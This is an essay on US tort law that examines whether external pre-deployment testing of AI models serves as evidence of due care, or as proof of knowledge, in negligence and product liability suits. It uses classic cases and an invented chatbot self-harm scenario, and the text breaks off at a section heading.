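# External pre-deployment testing as evidence of due care in AI liability cases

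## How courts judge a developer's care, and what outside testing adds to the record

In external pre-deployment testing, an evaluator outside the company that built an AI model tests the model before its release. The evaluator may be a private firm, a nonprofit or a government body. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards, and a result that reveals any of these is an adverse finding. If someone later sues the developer over harm the model caused, the developer may present the testing to the jury as proof that it took care, and the injured person may present an adverse finding as proof that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

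In the United States, AI liability cases fall mainly under tort law, the rules on when someone who causes harm must pay for it. These rules vary by state, and judges developed most of them case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). They apply to AI developers even without an AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and it counts evaluations for dangerous capabilities among the precautions a developer can take.

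The two branches of tort law that matter most here are negligence, which concerns careless conduct, and product liability, which concerns defective products. Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, of the two, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida has treated a chatbot as one.

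### Negligence

To win in negligence, the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty is the obligation to take care. Bryan Choi writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that defendants seldom contest it because modern courts define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The main exceptions concern the type of injury. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for financial loss or emotional distress alone, so on Ramakrishnan's reading, a family may have no claim if a chatbot causes their child severe distress but no physical injury.

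Breach is a failure to meet the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonably prudent developer would have taken in the circumstances. The standard is objective. Choi notes that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, though nobody would expect it to apply research that is not yet well established in practice. Industry custom, meaning what firms in the trade usually do, counts as evidence of reasonable care.

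The best-known account of how to weigh a precaution comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The man in charge of the barge had left it 21 hours before it broke loose. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help from two nearby tugs that had pumps. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), had to decide whether his absence amounted to a lack of care by the barge's owner. Hand reasoned that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

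B < P × L

Hand held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), jurors in a product case balance what the maker "knew or should have known" about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. Testing bears on what the maker should have known. If a defect puts lives at risk and reasonable tests would have revealed it, a maker that skipped those tests is negligent even if it didn't know about the defect.

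To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for the defendant to have foreseen harm of that general kind. The but-for requirement is difficult to meet when the alleged breach is a lack of testing, because, as California courts have accepted, a failure to test cannot by itself injure anyone. The plaintiff has to show what more testing would have led to, such as a postponed release or a stronger safeguard.

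Ramakrishnan disagrees with another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, who argues that the opacity of AI models will make it too hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused harm, and that developers should therefore pay for the harm their models cause whether or not they were careless. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often require less proof of causation when there is strong proof of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where a careless act had raised the risk of one sort of accident and that sort of accident had followed.

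Harm, finally, means an actual injury. A reckless release that hurts nobody supports no negligence claim.

### Product liability

A product liability plaintiff need not prove carelessness. It is generally enough that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time and that the defect caused the injury. The usual list of defects comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow and that CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reprints:

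- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as when one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, which every unit shares. One California case concerned an earthmoving machine without rear-view mirrors.
- A warning defect, or failure to warn, is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. A telescope with poor instructions for attaching its sun filter had one.

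Users of a hosted chatbot all reach much the same model, so AI cases are likely to turn on design and warnings.

California has two tests for design defects, which Acting Chief Justice Tobriner set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker jumped from a high-lift loader that seemed about to tip over, and falling lumber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. Tobriner held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. For the risk-benefit test, jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the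 risks.

These factors resemble Hand's, but Tobriner wrote that jurors "must focus on the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". A maker that took reasonable precautions can still lose if the design proves unsafe in hindsight, so diligent testing is not a complete defense to a design claim in California. The test results still matter because they bear on how likely the danger was and whether engineers could have reduced it. States differ on these rules, and the contrast with negligence is often weaker in practice. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability law.

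Ramakrishnan doubts that the design question always suits AI models. An automated process of trial and error finds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so developers do not design them. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little to notice a hidden tendency, Ramakrishnan argues, asking jurors about "an alternative design" would confuse them, whereas the negligence instruction directs them to how much testing was enough.

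The maker's knowledge matters again in failure-to-warn claims. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the maker distributed the product. Courts hold the maker to the knowledge of an expert in the field. A developer might still argue that a strange new behaviour in its model was not knowable at release, but it can hardly do so if an evaluator had already described the behaviour in writing.

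### Damages and the burden of proof

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills and can also cover pain and suffering. In exceptional cases the jury may add punitive damages for egregious conduct, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. Ramakrishnan notes that a company that investigates its risks can cite its diligence as proof of care, but that the test record may also help the plaintiff prove causation, and that it exposes the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk.

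For most facts, the plaintiff must show only that a claim is "more likely to be true than not true", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove*. Punitive damages often require stronger proof. Several western states require clear and convincing evidence, according to the commentary on the Ninth Circuit's *Punitive Damages* instruction for federal juries. California judges tell jurors this means "highly probable", following the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025).

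### The papers that outside testing produces

An outside test produces documents from start to finish. The developer and the evaluator sign a contract that sets which risks the evaluator will examine, with what access and for how long. The evaluator writes a report, and the developer's staff exchange messages about it. Engineers log their fixes, and someone with authority records the decision to release. The developer then publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and known risks. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand relevant documents through discovery, when each side must hand over documents to the other. The developer may try to withhold some of them under a privilege, such as the one for confidential legal advice.

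A developer could also be sued over its choice of evaluator. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a copy of a dangerous model to a testing organisation it has not properly vetted. A malicious insider there steals the model and uses it to cause harm. The victims could sue the developer for negligence but not under product liability, because nobody had sold or commercially distributed the model.

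### An invented case

A developer plans to launch a chatbot on June 1 and hires an evaluator to test how it treats users who talk about self-harm. On May 18, the evaluator reports that the safeguards work in short conversations but fail in long ones. In 30 of 100 trials, the chatbot stops directing users to help after about a hundred exchanges. The developer launches on time. In August, a user dies by suicide after a very long conversation with the chatbot. The family sues, and their lawyers obtain six documents in discovery.

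| Document | Contents | Legal elements |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and scope | Four weeks of access; self-harm tests in short and long conversations | Breach: the risks the developer thought worth testing |
| Evaluator's report | Failure in 30 of 100 long conversations | Breach and design defect: likelihood of harm. Failure to warn: knowledge. Causation |
| Internal messages | A manager's remark that the problem is real but the launch date cannot move | Breach; punitive damages |
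| Log of fixes | A repair that needs four weeks of work, still unfinished in August | Breach: burden of the precaution. Design defect: feasibility of a safer design. Causation |
| Release decision | An executive's signed approval, with the finding on a list of accepted risks | Breach; punitive damages |
| System card | A statement that outside experts tested the self-harm safeguards, with results for short conversations only | Failure to warn |

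None of these papers is needed to prove harm, and the developer is unlikely to dispute that it owed a duty of care. Most of them bear on breach, and Hand's formula shows why. Suppose that before the test the developer had good reason to put the chance of such a death at 1 in 1,000, that a court would value the loss at $10 million, and that a four-week delay would cost $2 million and remove the risk. The expected loss (P × L) is then $10,000, so the delay is not worth its cost. Now suppose the evaluator's finding raises the estimate to 1 in 4. The expected loss becomes $2.5 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so launching on June 1 falls short of reasonable care. The model has not changed, but the developer now knows more about it. Real cases do not have such neat figures, and the two sides would dispute every one. Jurors could also credit the developer for commissioning the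 test and still find it careless for launching before the repair.

The report also helps the family prove causation. They do not have to guess what further testing would have uncovered, because the evaluator had already found the failure and the engineers had a fix in mind. But the finding has to closely match what happened to the user. If the user had died after one short conversation, a finding about long conversations would prove little.

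If the court treats the chatbot as a product, the failure rate and the log of fixes become evidence about its design, and in California the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The system card is a poor defence to the warning claim because it omits the one result that mattered. A fuller card would have helped somewhat, but jurors might doubt that an ordinary user reads such a document. The manager's remark and the signed approval are the evidence most likely to support punitive damages.

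If the developer had waited four weeks, repaired the safeguard and had the evaluator repeat the test with good results, much of the same file would support its defence. A negligence claim over a later death would be much weaker, though a California design claim might survive. If the contract had instead left long conversations out of the testing, the report would contain no adverse finding, but the family would argue that a careful developer should have tested the conversations in which people are most likely to confide in a chatbot.

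How far outside testing protects a developer in court therefore depends on whether it helps the defence in negligence and product liability cases, how courts treat an industry's customary safety testing, and whether a documented adverse finding that nobody acted on makes the developer's position worse.

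## Rulings on industry custom in negligence cases

In a negligence case, a defendant can show that it followed industry custom, and a plaintiff can show that the defendant departed from it. Judges admit both kinds of evidence, but outside medicine and a few other professions they seldom treat either as conclusive.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release similar chatbots, and each chatbot contributes to a user's death. Alder hired an outside evaluator before release, as many of its rivals do, while Birch relied on its own staff. Whether real AI developers have such a custom is a question of fact that the party relying on it would have to prove. The rulings mostly suggest that Alder is in a stronger position than Birch, but with a smaller advantage than Alder might hope for.

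### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and on March 8 it predicted increasing easterly winds. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified that radio reports had influenced them. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but they belonged to the captains and did not work properly.

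In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), Judge Coxe of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held a tug owner at fault even though no statute required coastwise tugs to carry radio receivers. One captain had testified that 90 percent of these tugs had radios, and Coxe concluded that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". In his view, the owner had therefore departed from custom.

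Learned Hand heard the appeal in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he set out his negligence formula in the case of the *Anna C*. He reached the same result as Coxe, who had counted the radios on board, but he considered how many owners provided them. Hand wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and that the others left the matter to their crews.

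The owner could therefore argue that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Hand rejected this defence. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. It also gave a slow tug, with barges strung out half a mile behind it, warnings it could get no other way. Both captains said they would have taken shelter if they had received the forecast, although Hand gave less weight to one answer because of how the lawyer had worded the question.

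Hand found "no custom at all" on radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He wrote that in that situation those who thought the device necessary were right and the others were "too slack". But the passage about a lagging trade made the case famous, and people often retell the facts to match it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes sailing without a radio as the common practice.

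This narrower ground is the one that threatens Birch. Elizabeth Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells, notes in *Negligence & AI* (2026) that AI companies may defend themselves by arguing that no settled industry standard existed at the time. After *T.J. Hooper*, that argument cannot be a complete defense. Even if only some developers hire evaluators, a court can find that reasonable care requires it.

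Hand can hardly have meant that every precaution one firm adopts becomes compulsory for the rest, since he had already found that radios were cheap and valuable. The family suing Birch would need similar proof of what outside testing costs, and some reason to think that outside evaluators find dangers a developer's own staff miss. To show causation, they would also need evidence like the captains' answers, such as testimony from a Birch executive that a bad result would have delayed the launch. Evidence that a rival had postponed a release after a similar finding would also help, as the four tugs in the breakwater helped the cargo owners.

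The broader passage is a problem for Alder. Suppose its evaluator, like every other evaluator, tested only short conversations, and the user died after a very long one. Alder followed the custom, but the family could argue that the whole trade had lagged and that longer tests would have cost little.

Lawyers would argue over what the custom is, as Judges Coxe and Hand disagreed about tugboat radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. "Outside testing" could mean a month of paid work with full access to the model, or a few days of access for volunteers. A looser definition makes the custom easier to prove but makes compliance weaker evidence of due care.

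### The shower door

*Trimarco v. Klein*, decided by the New York Appellate Division in 1981, arose from an accident in July 1976. Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his New York apartment, in a building dating from 1953, when the glass door of the enclosure shattered and cut him badly. He and his wife had assumed the door was safety glass, but it was ordinary glass. A jury set damages at $400,000 and deducted 40 percent for Trimarco's own carelessness, leaving $240,000.

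Trimarco's case rested largely on custom. An expert testified that builders had commonly used shatterproof materials for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass around bathtubs. The landlords' managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed shower glass had customarily chosen safety glass or plastic. The Appellate Division still dismissed the claim, reasoning that the landlords had no duty to replace the door unless a complaint from Trimarco or a similar accident in the building had alerted them to the danger.

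In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), Judge Fuchsberg of the New York Court of Appeals held that the evidence of custom was strong enough for a jury. He explained that custom is informative because it reflects the judgement and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practicable, and gives others the chance to learn the safe way of doing things. A custom need not be universal; it is enough that it is fairly well defined and belongs to the same business, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to know.

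The jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable, since customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". Fuchsberg quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes: "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". Holmes held, however, that what ought to be done depends on reasonable prudence.

Trimarco nonetheless had to go through a second trial on liability. The trial judge had shown jurors a 1972 statute that required safety glass in new bathroom enclosures from July 1973. Trimarco's door was older, so the statute did not protect him. The judge had told jurors to treat the statute as just one piece of evidence, but Fuchsberg concluded that admitting it had still prejudiced the landlords.

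Birch might say that nobody told it about the flaw in its chatbot. The landlords had a similar defence, and the case still went to a jury. If outside testing is a well-defined custom among developers, jurors may conclude that Birch knew or should have known of the precaution.

*Trimarco* could also affect older models. The managing agent described a custom for installing or replacing glass, not for removing old doors. Yet Fuchsberg let jurors decide whether the modest price of safety glass and its growing use had made an old door unreasonably dangerous by 1976. A developer could face the same argument if it still offers a model it released before outside testing became common. The comparison is imperfect, because a New York statute required landlords to keep every part of their buildings in good repair.

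The opinion helps Alder where it says that following an accepted practice "may establish due care". Fuchsberg's example was a railroad that left the switch on a temporary siding unlocked, as was customary. Alder would have to prove that the custom existed and that its own testing conformed to it. If rivals gave their evaluators four weeks and Alder gave its evaluators three days, the evidence of custom would help the family instead.

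Experts usually supply this kind of proof. In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead*, a New York trial judge limited the testimony of the plaintiff's consultant on sports and recreational safety. The appeals court, relying on *Trimarco*, held that this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. Both developers should therefore expect competing expert testimony about what competent evaluators do.

### Custom as a floor or a ceiling

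Under Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, following a custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent but does not rule out negligence, according to the text quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an online casebook. The same section treats departing from a custom as evidence of negligence, but does not require the jury to find it. Thaddeus Pope calls the first rule a shield and the second a sword in his teaching slides on the standard of care.

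Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, write that the legal system treats industry custom "as a floor of knowledge, not as a ceiling of obligation". Section 13 supports the point about obligation, because a court may demand more than the trade does. A Missouri treatise chapter, vLex's *Industry Custom* (2017), adds that a court may find that a custom falls short of ordinary care even when the evidence of it is unchallenged.

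Calling industry custom a floor suggests that any firm below it is negligent, and section 13 does not go that far. Birch could try to show that its internal testers ran the same tests with more time and fuller access than any outside evaluator gets. A jury could accept this as reasonable care even though it departs from custom. The trial judge in *Trimarco* told jurors that another landlord's better or safer practice "does not establish a standard", and Fuchsberg approved the instruction.

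Section 13 helps Alder modestly. According to the official commentary, which H2O also quotes, complying with custom confirms that a defendant "has behaved in an ordinary way". This answers any suggestion that Alder was unusually reckless, but the jury may still find the ordinary way inadequate.

Jurors may give a voluntary standard great weight or reject it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law", which is too strong if it means that a developer must follow them.

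### Doctors and Choi's proposal for AI developers

Doctors have traditionally had more protection because professional custom sets the standard of care in malpractice cases, and a doctor is liable only for departing from it. Experts testify about what the profession does, and jurors do not ask whether it should do better. Where doctors disagree, following a minority school of thought can be enough to meet the standard.

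Choi argues that this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better than reasonable care does. Reasonable care works well as a standard when people broadly agree on what is sensible, but software engineers have long disagreed about how to build software, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. AI practice is also changing quickly. The AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". Judging developers by actual practice would let different approaches develop.

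Choi does not see this as letting the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to state in court what the industry's practices are, which would make those practices more transparent. Plaintiffs could still win cases involving obviously unacceptable practices without an expert. Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

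Such a standard would help Alder a great deal. If its testing matched the custom, the family could no longer argue that the whole industry had lagged behind, unless the custom was plainly unacceptable. The standard might also help Birch. If an established minority of developers test only in-house, Birch could argue that it followed a recognised school of practice. A rule meant to respect expert practice could therefore weaken the legal pressure to use external testers.

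There are several reasons to doubt that courts will defer to custom in AI cases as they do in malpractice cases. Hurwitz and Lu found no strong equivalent of that deference in the technology cases they surveyed. They point out that doctors need a licence and answer to a disciplinary body as well as to the courts, whereas AI engineers have no licensing requirement or disciplinary body. Choi accepts that many commentators think licensing is essential to professional status but does not fully agree. Insurers did not offer malpractice policies for AI professionals when Choi wrote in 2024.

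Choi's own account also gives some reason to expect agreement, since commercial developers use fairly similar methods and the community that builds the leading models is small. If practices converge, the main reason for deferring to competing schools weakens. If only a few companies set the custom, deferring to it would let likely defendants write their own standard of care.

The medical rule is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute finalised a Restatement of medical malpractice law. It adopts a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a casebook supplement. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls this a fundamental shift because the test becomes whether medical peers regard the conduct as competent. Restatements do not bind judges, so some states may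 keep the old rule for doctors. But it would be odd for courts to extend that rule to an unlicensed industry just as the leading summary of malpractice law moves away from it.

Medicine also has a custom that grew partly out of litigation. Hurwitz and Lu recount that cautious doctors hesitated to use X-rays after they were first demonstrated in 1895. Courts began admitting X-ray images as evidence within about two years, and surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases for their own protection. Outside testing of AI models could spread the same way, with lawyers recommending it before engineers agree on its value.

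### A survey of 107 technology cases

*T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco* are leading cases, but they do not show how often courts take the same approach to newer technology. Hurwitz and Lu looked for a broader pattern. Their definition of "standards" includes custom, government regulations, the published standards of engineering bodies and companies' internal policies.

Searches of Westlaw, a legal database, and a manual review of the results produced 107 cases covering both negligence and product liability. Some searches were for decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near "liability". Others combined the names of standards bodies with terms from product cases, such as "safer alternative design". The manual review kept only decisions that discussed in substance how a standard bore on the outcome.

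Hurwitz and Lu sort these cases by seven questions:

- What kind of claim is it?
- What does the party offering the standard want to prove?
- Who wrote the standard?
- Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
- Does it date from the time of the conduct or from later?
- Has an expert witness applied it reliably?
- Has a statute or federal regulation given it more force than ordinary evidence?

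Answers to the second question vary the most. The table gives one ruling for each answer, with a possible parallel in a case about outside testing.

| What the party wants to prove | Ruling, as Hurwitz and Lu describe it | Possible parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | *Syngenta* (2017): no duty arose from an alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy | A public promise to have every model tested |
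| Breach or defect | *Bhoodai* (2022): jurors could weigh international standards, but a violation was not an automatic breach | Rivals' practice of hiring evaluators |
| Feasibility | *Sappington* (2008): a later standard could help show that a safer design was possible | A later test protocol, offered to show that the test was possible at release |
| Knowledge | *Fillingane* (2002): a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 | A protocol from before the release that describes the danger |
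| The user's fault | *Whyte* (2003): the court excluded a hammer standard that jurors might have thought bound the user | Terms of use that forbid what the user typed |
| Misleading claims | *Herrera* (2023): experts could say that the defendant promoted its compliance without testing for it | A system card that overstates an evaluator's work |
| Punitive damages | *Hernandez* (2015): a punitive claim failed where a forklift met industry and workplace standards | Outside testing, offered to rebut conscious disregard |

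The main finding is that "compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself". In the negligence cases, judges treated standards as evidence of which risks were foreseeable and which precautions were practicable. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for example, a federal court in Michigan treated both an electrical safety code and the company's internal standards as relevant but not binding, according to Hurwitz and Lu. Most of the exceptions came from statutes or federal regulation. The law was less settled in strict product liability cases, where some courts kept compliance evidence from the jury altogether.

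The survey is better evidence of how judges reason than of how often defendants win. Hurwitz and Lu say that it is not a comprehensive dataset and is too small for statistical analysis. They do not report how many of the 107 cases each side won. Because they searched published decisions for disputes about standards, they would have missed cases that settled without a published decision and many in which a jury accepted the defendant's evidence of compliance. Much of the benefit of good testing records to defendants may come in those cases.

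The text itself also calls for some caution. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of Parts IV and V, which contain the survey and its application to AI, from case summaries and outlines that Hurwitz and Lu gave it. They then revised the draft. They also asked the model whether it was making anything up and told it to look for a false citation, but at least two errors remain in the published article. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *T.J. Hooper*, but the phrase is not in Hand's opinion. Another combines two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, in a single citation. The central finding does not depend on these footnotes, and it agrees with section 13, *T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco*, but the descriptions of less familiar cases are less reliable.

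The misquoted phrase accompanies one of the article's better arguments, which is that custom deserves weight because it reflects experience, and a new industry has had little time to gain any. Fuchsberg likewise attributed the value of custom to the experience of many people. If AI developers began using outside evaluators only recently, Alder's compliance with that custom is weaker evidence of due care than a railroad's compliance with a decades-old practice, and Birch's departure from it is weaker evidence of negligence.

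Whether a standard applies to the risk may matter even more. Suppose that Alder and its rivals all hire outsiders to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. In a case about a user's suicide, following that custom would do little to help Alder's defense, and Birch's failure to follow it would do little to help the family suing Birch. Hurwitz and Lu give a similar example, in which a company has a process for managing risk but never considers how conversations about self-harm might escalate in a companion app for young people.

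Plaintiffs may also ask who wrote the standard. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), according to Hurwitz and Lu, the court noted concerns about whether a standards committee represented a broad cross-section of interests. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant 2025), a study of standards for self-driving cars, cites a plaintiffs' lawyer who wrote in 1965 that such codes are a compromise between safe and unsafe practice. Marchant replies that committees often include academics, officials and advocacy groups as well as companies. Marchant argues that compliance should partly protect a defendant and that noncompliance should partly support the plaintiff's case, a position close to section 13. Marchant has some stake in the matter as chair of a working group that is writing a standard on AI governance. If Alder tested to a protocol that developers had written for themselves, it would help its lawyers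 to know who else contributed.

### Standards published after the release

Lawsuits often reach trial years after the events, and the industry may have published new standards since the developer released its model. A plaintiff may offer a later standard to show what the industry already knew at the time of release or what it was already able to do, and courts distinguish between these two uses.

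Judges are wary of treating a later standard as proof of what an industry knew earlier. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, only about a year separated the standard's publication from the period in dispute, but the plaintiff still needed other proof of what people in the industry had known. Judges more readily accept a later standard as evidence that a safer design was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, the plaintiff could rely on one to support the claim that a more stable design had been feasible.

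Suppose Birch released its chatbot in 2026 and, in 2028, a standards body calls for outside testing of long conversations. The family could offer the standard to support an expert's opinion that the test was possible in 2026, provided the necessary methods existed by then. The standard would not by itself prove that developers knew of the danger in 2026, so the family would also want research papers or rivals' system cards from before the release.

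Alder would face the same argument if its evaluator had used a weaker protocol. Having kept a copy of the protocol in force at the time would help. In *Saunders*, experts compared an installation with later editions of the electrical code, and the court remarked on the odd lack of evidence about compliance when the work was done.

Plaintiffs risk a retrial if they show jurors a newer rule that never applied to the defendant, as happened in *Trimarco*. Judge Fuchsberg wrote that safety-glass installations between 1973 and 1976 could count towards proof of a growing custom, even though the statute was inadmissible. Likewise, the family could show how many developers had adopted outside testing by the time of the death, without telling jurors about a later law.

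The relevant date is less clear for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to cite each safety update as proof that the developer could have made it earlier, while developers object that this would punish them for improving their models. The law for machines that are not changed after sale offers limited guidance on this point.

### A developer's own policies and promises

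Where there is no settled custom, a plaintiff may rely on the company's own rules. Och expects plaintiffs to cite internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts treat internal policies much as they treat custom, as relevant but not decisive. They cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts criminal case, for the point that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk.

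Alder can be in a worse position than Birch if it breaks its own testing policy. Suppose Alder's policy forbids a release until the evaluator has checked the engineers' repairs, and Alder launches without the check. Birch has no such policy to break. Alder can still say that it did more testing than Birch, but the family can show that Alder's own managers had thought the check necessary. If Birch had also adopted a policy of outside testing and then ignored it, the family could point to both the industry's practice and Birch's own policy.

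Och advises developers to put their policies in writing, even though writing nothing down might seem safer, and to make them realistic, matched to the level of risk and demonstrably put into practice. The advice makes sense under *T.J. Hooper*, because a developer without a policy can still lose to a plaintiff who proves that reasonable care required testing. However, the advice also gives companies a reason to promise only what they are sure to do.

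A more ambitious argument is that a published commitment creates a legal duty of its own, as a "voluntary undertaking". According to Hurwitz and Lu, an aspirational programme is usually not enough. The plaintiff typically has to show that someone relied on the commitment or that the defendant's conduct increased the risk. In the *Syngenta* litigation over genetically modified corn, which concerned purely financial losses, the court rejected a duty based on an alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy.

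The argument may add little where plaintiffs' claims are strongest. A bereaved family can rely on the developer's ordinary duty of care and use the broken promise as evidence of breach. A new duty would most help a plaintiff with a purely financial loss, but *Syngenta* is discouraging for such claims.

Reliance could make a difference, however. Suppose Birch assures a school district that outside experts test every model before release, and the district therefore skips its own trial of the chatbot. Birch then releases an update that no outsider has tested, and a pupil is harmed. The pupil's family would have a much better argument for a voluntary undertaking than someone who only found the promise on Birch's website after the accident. Alder could make the same promise with less risk, as long as it had its updates tested too.

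## Rulings on safety testing in product liability cases

In a negligence case, jurors can weigh everything a developer did to test its model, because they have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A strict liability claim over a defective design is about the product rather than the maker's conduct, so judges disagree about how much the jury should hear about the maker's safety testing.

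Suppose Alder's evaluator tested the chatbot for four weeks, found that its safeguards failed in 2 of 100 long conversations, and concluded that it met a published safety standard. In a negligence trial, all of this would help show Alder's care. In a strict liability trial, only the failure rate is clearly evidence about the chatbot. The four weeks of testing show how Alder behaved, and the conclusion is another organisation's opinion. A judge might admit the failure rate and exclude the rest.

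### The scaffold in Pennsylvania

Michael Sullivan was working on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed and he fell through. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and Sullivan argued that a worker could accidentally rotate the pins off the platform. He sued the maker, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's. At trial he dropped his negligence claim, leaving only strict liability.

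The trial judge excluded testimony from the defendants' expert that the design met the standards of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, and ANSI, a private standards body. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, defence counsel covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

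In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Justice Mundy (2023) agreed with the trial judge. Pennsylvania follows section 402A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a seller liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". Mundy reasoned that evidence of compliance shows only that a standards body would approve of the product, and draws jurors' attention to the maker's conduct. But evidence of the "underlying attributes" that make a product compliant is "presumably admissible".

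On that reasoning, Alder could not tell jurors that its chatbot met the standard, but it could probably offer the failure rate. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because an expert who presents the failure rate has to explain how the evaluator measured it, and the jurors then learn that Alder hired an evaluator.

Only three of the six justices supported Mundy's rule. Justice Donohue (2023) agreed with the result because the defendants had never shown the trial judge the standards themselves or linked them to the factors jurors must weigh. Donohue also wanted to know whether the maker or a third party had certified the scaffold. In an earlier case about ladders, manufacturers had tested their own products against an ANSI standard on an honour system. Alder could answer that concern with its outside evaluator. But Donohue would still let a judge exclude a standard if arguments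 over its origins and meaning risked becoming a trial within the trial.

Chief Justice Todd (2023) dissented, citing an industry group's count, in which 44 states admitted evidence of compliance with government standards and 46 admitted evidence of compliance with voluntary ones. Todd also thought it unfair that Pennsylvania plaintiffs may prove that a product violates a standard while defendants may not prove that it complies. If that rule stands, Alder could not tell jurors that the chatbot passed a published test, though the family suing Alder could tell them if it failed one.

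Bexis (2024), a legal blogger who handled the defence side of the appeal, doubts that the one-sided rule can survive Mundy's reasoning, because if a standards body's approval is irrelevant, its disapproval should be too. Bexis also points out that three votes out of six do not make a precedent, so Hurwitz and Lu overstate Mundy's rule when they present it as a holding of the state's highest court. For now, Pennsylvania's state trial judges must apply much the same rule anyway, because a 2021 intermediate court decision that excluded the same evidence still binds them.

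### The pickup truck in California

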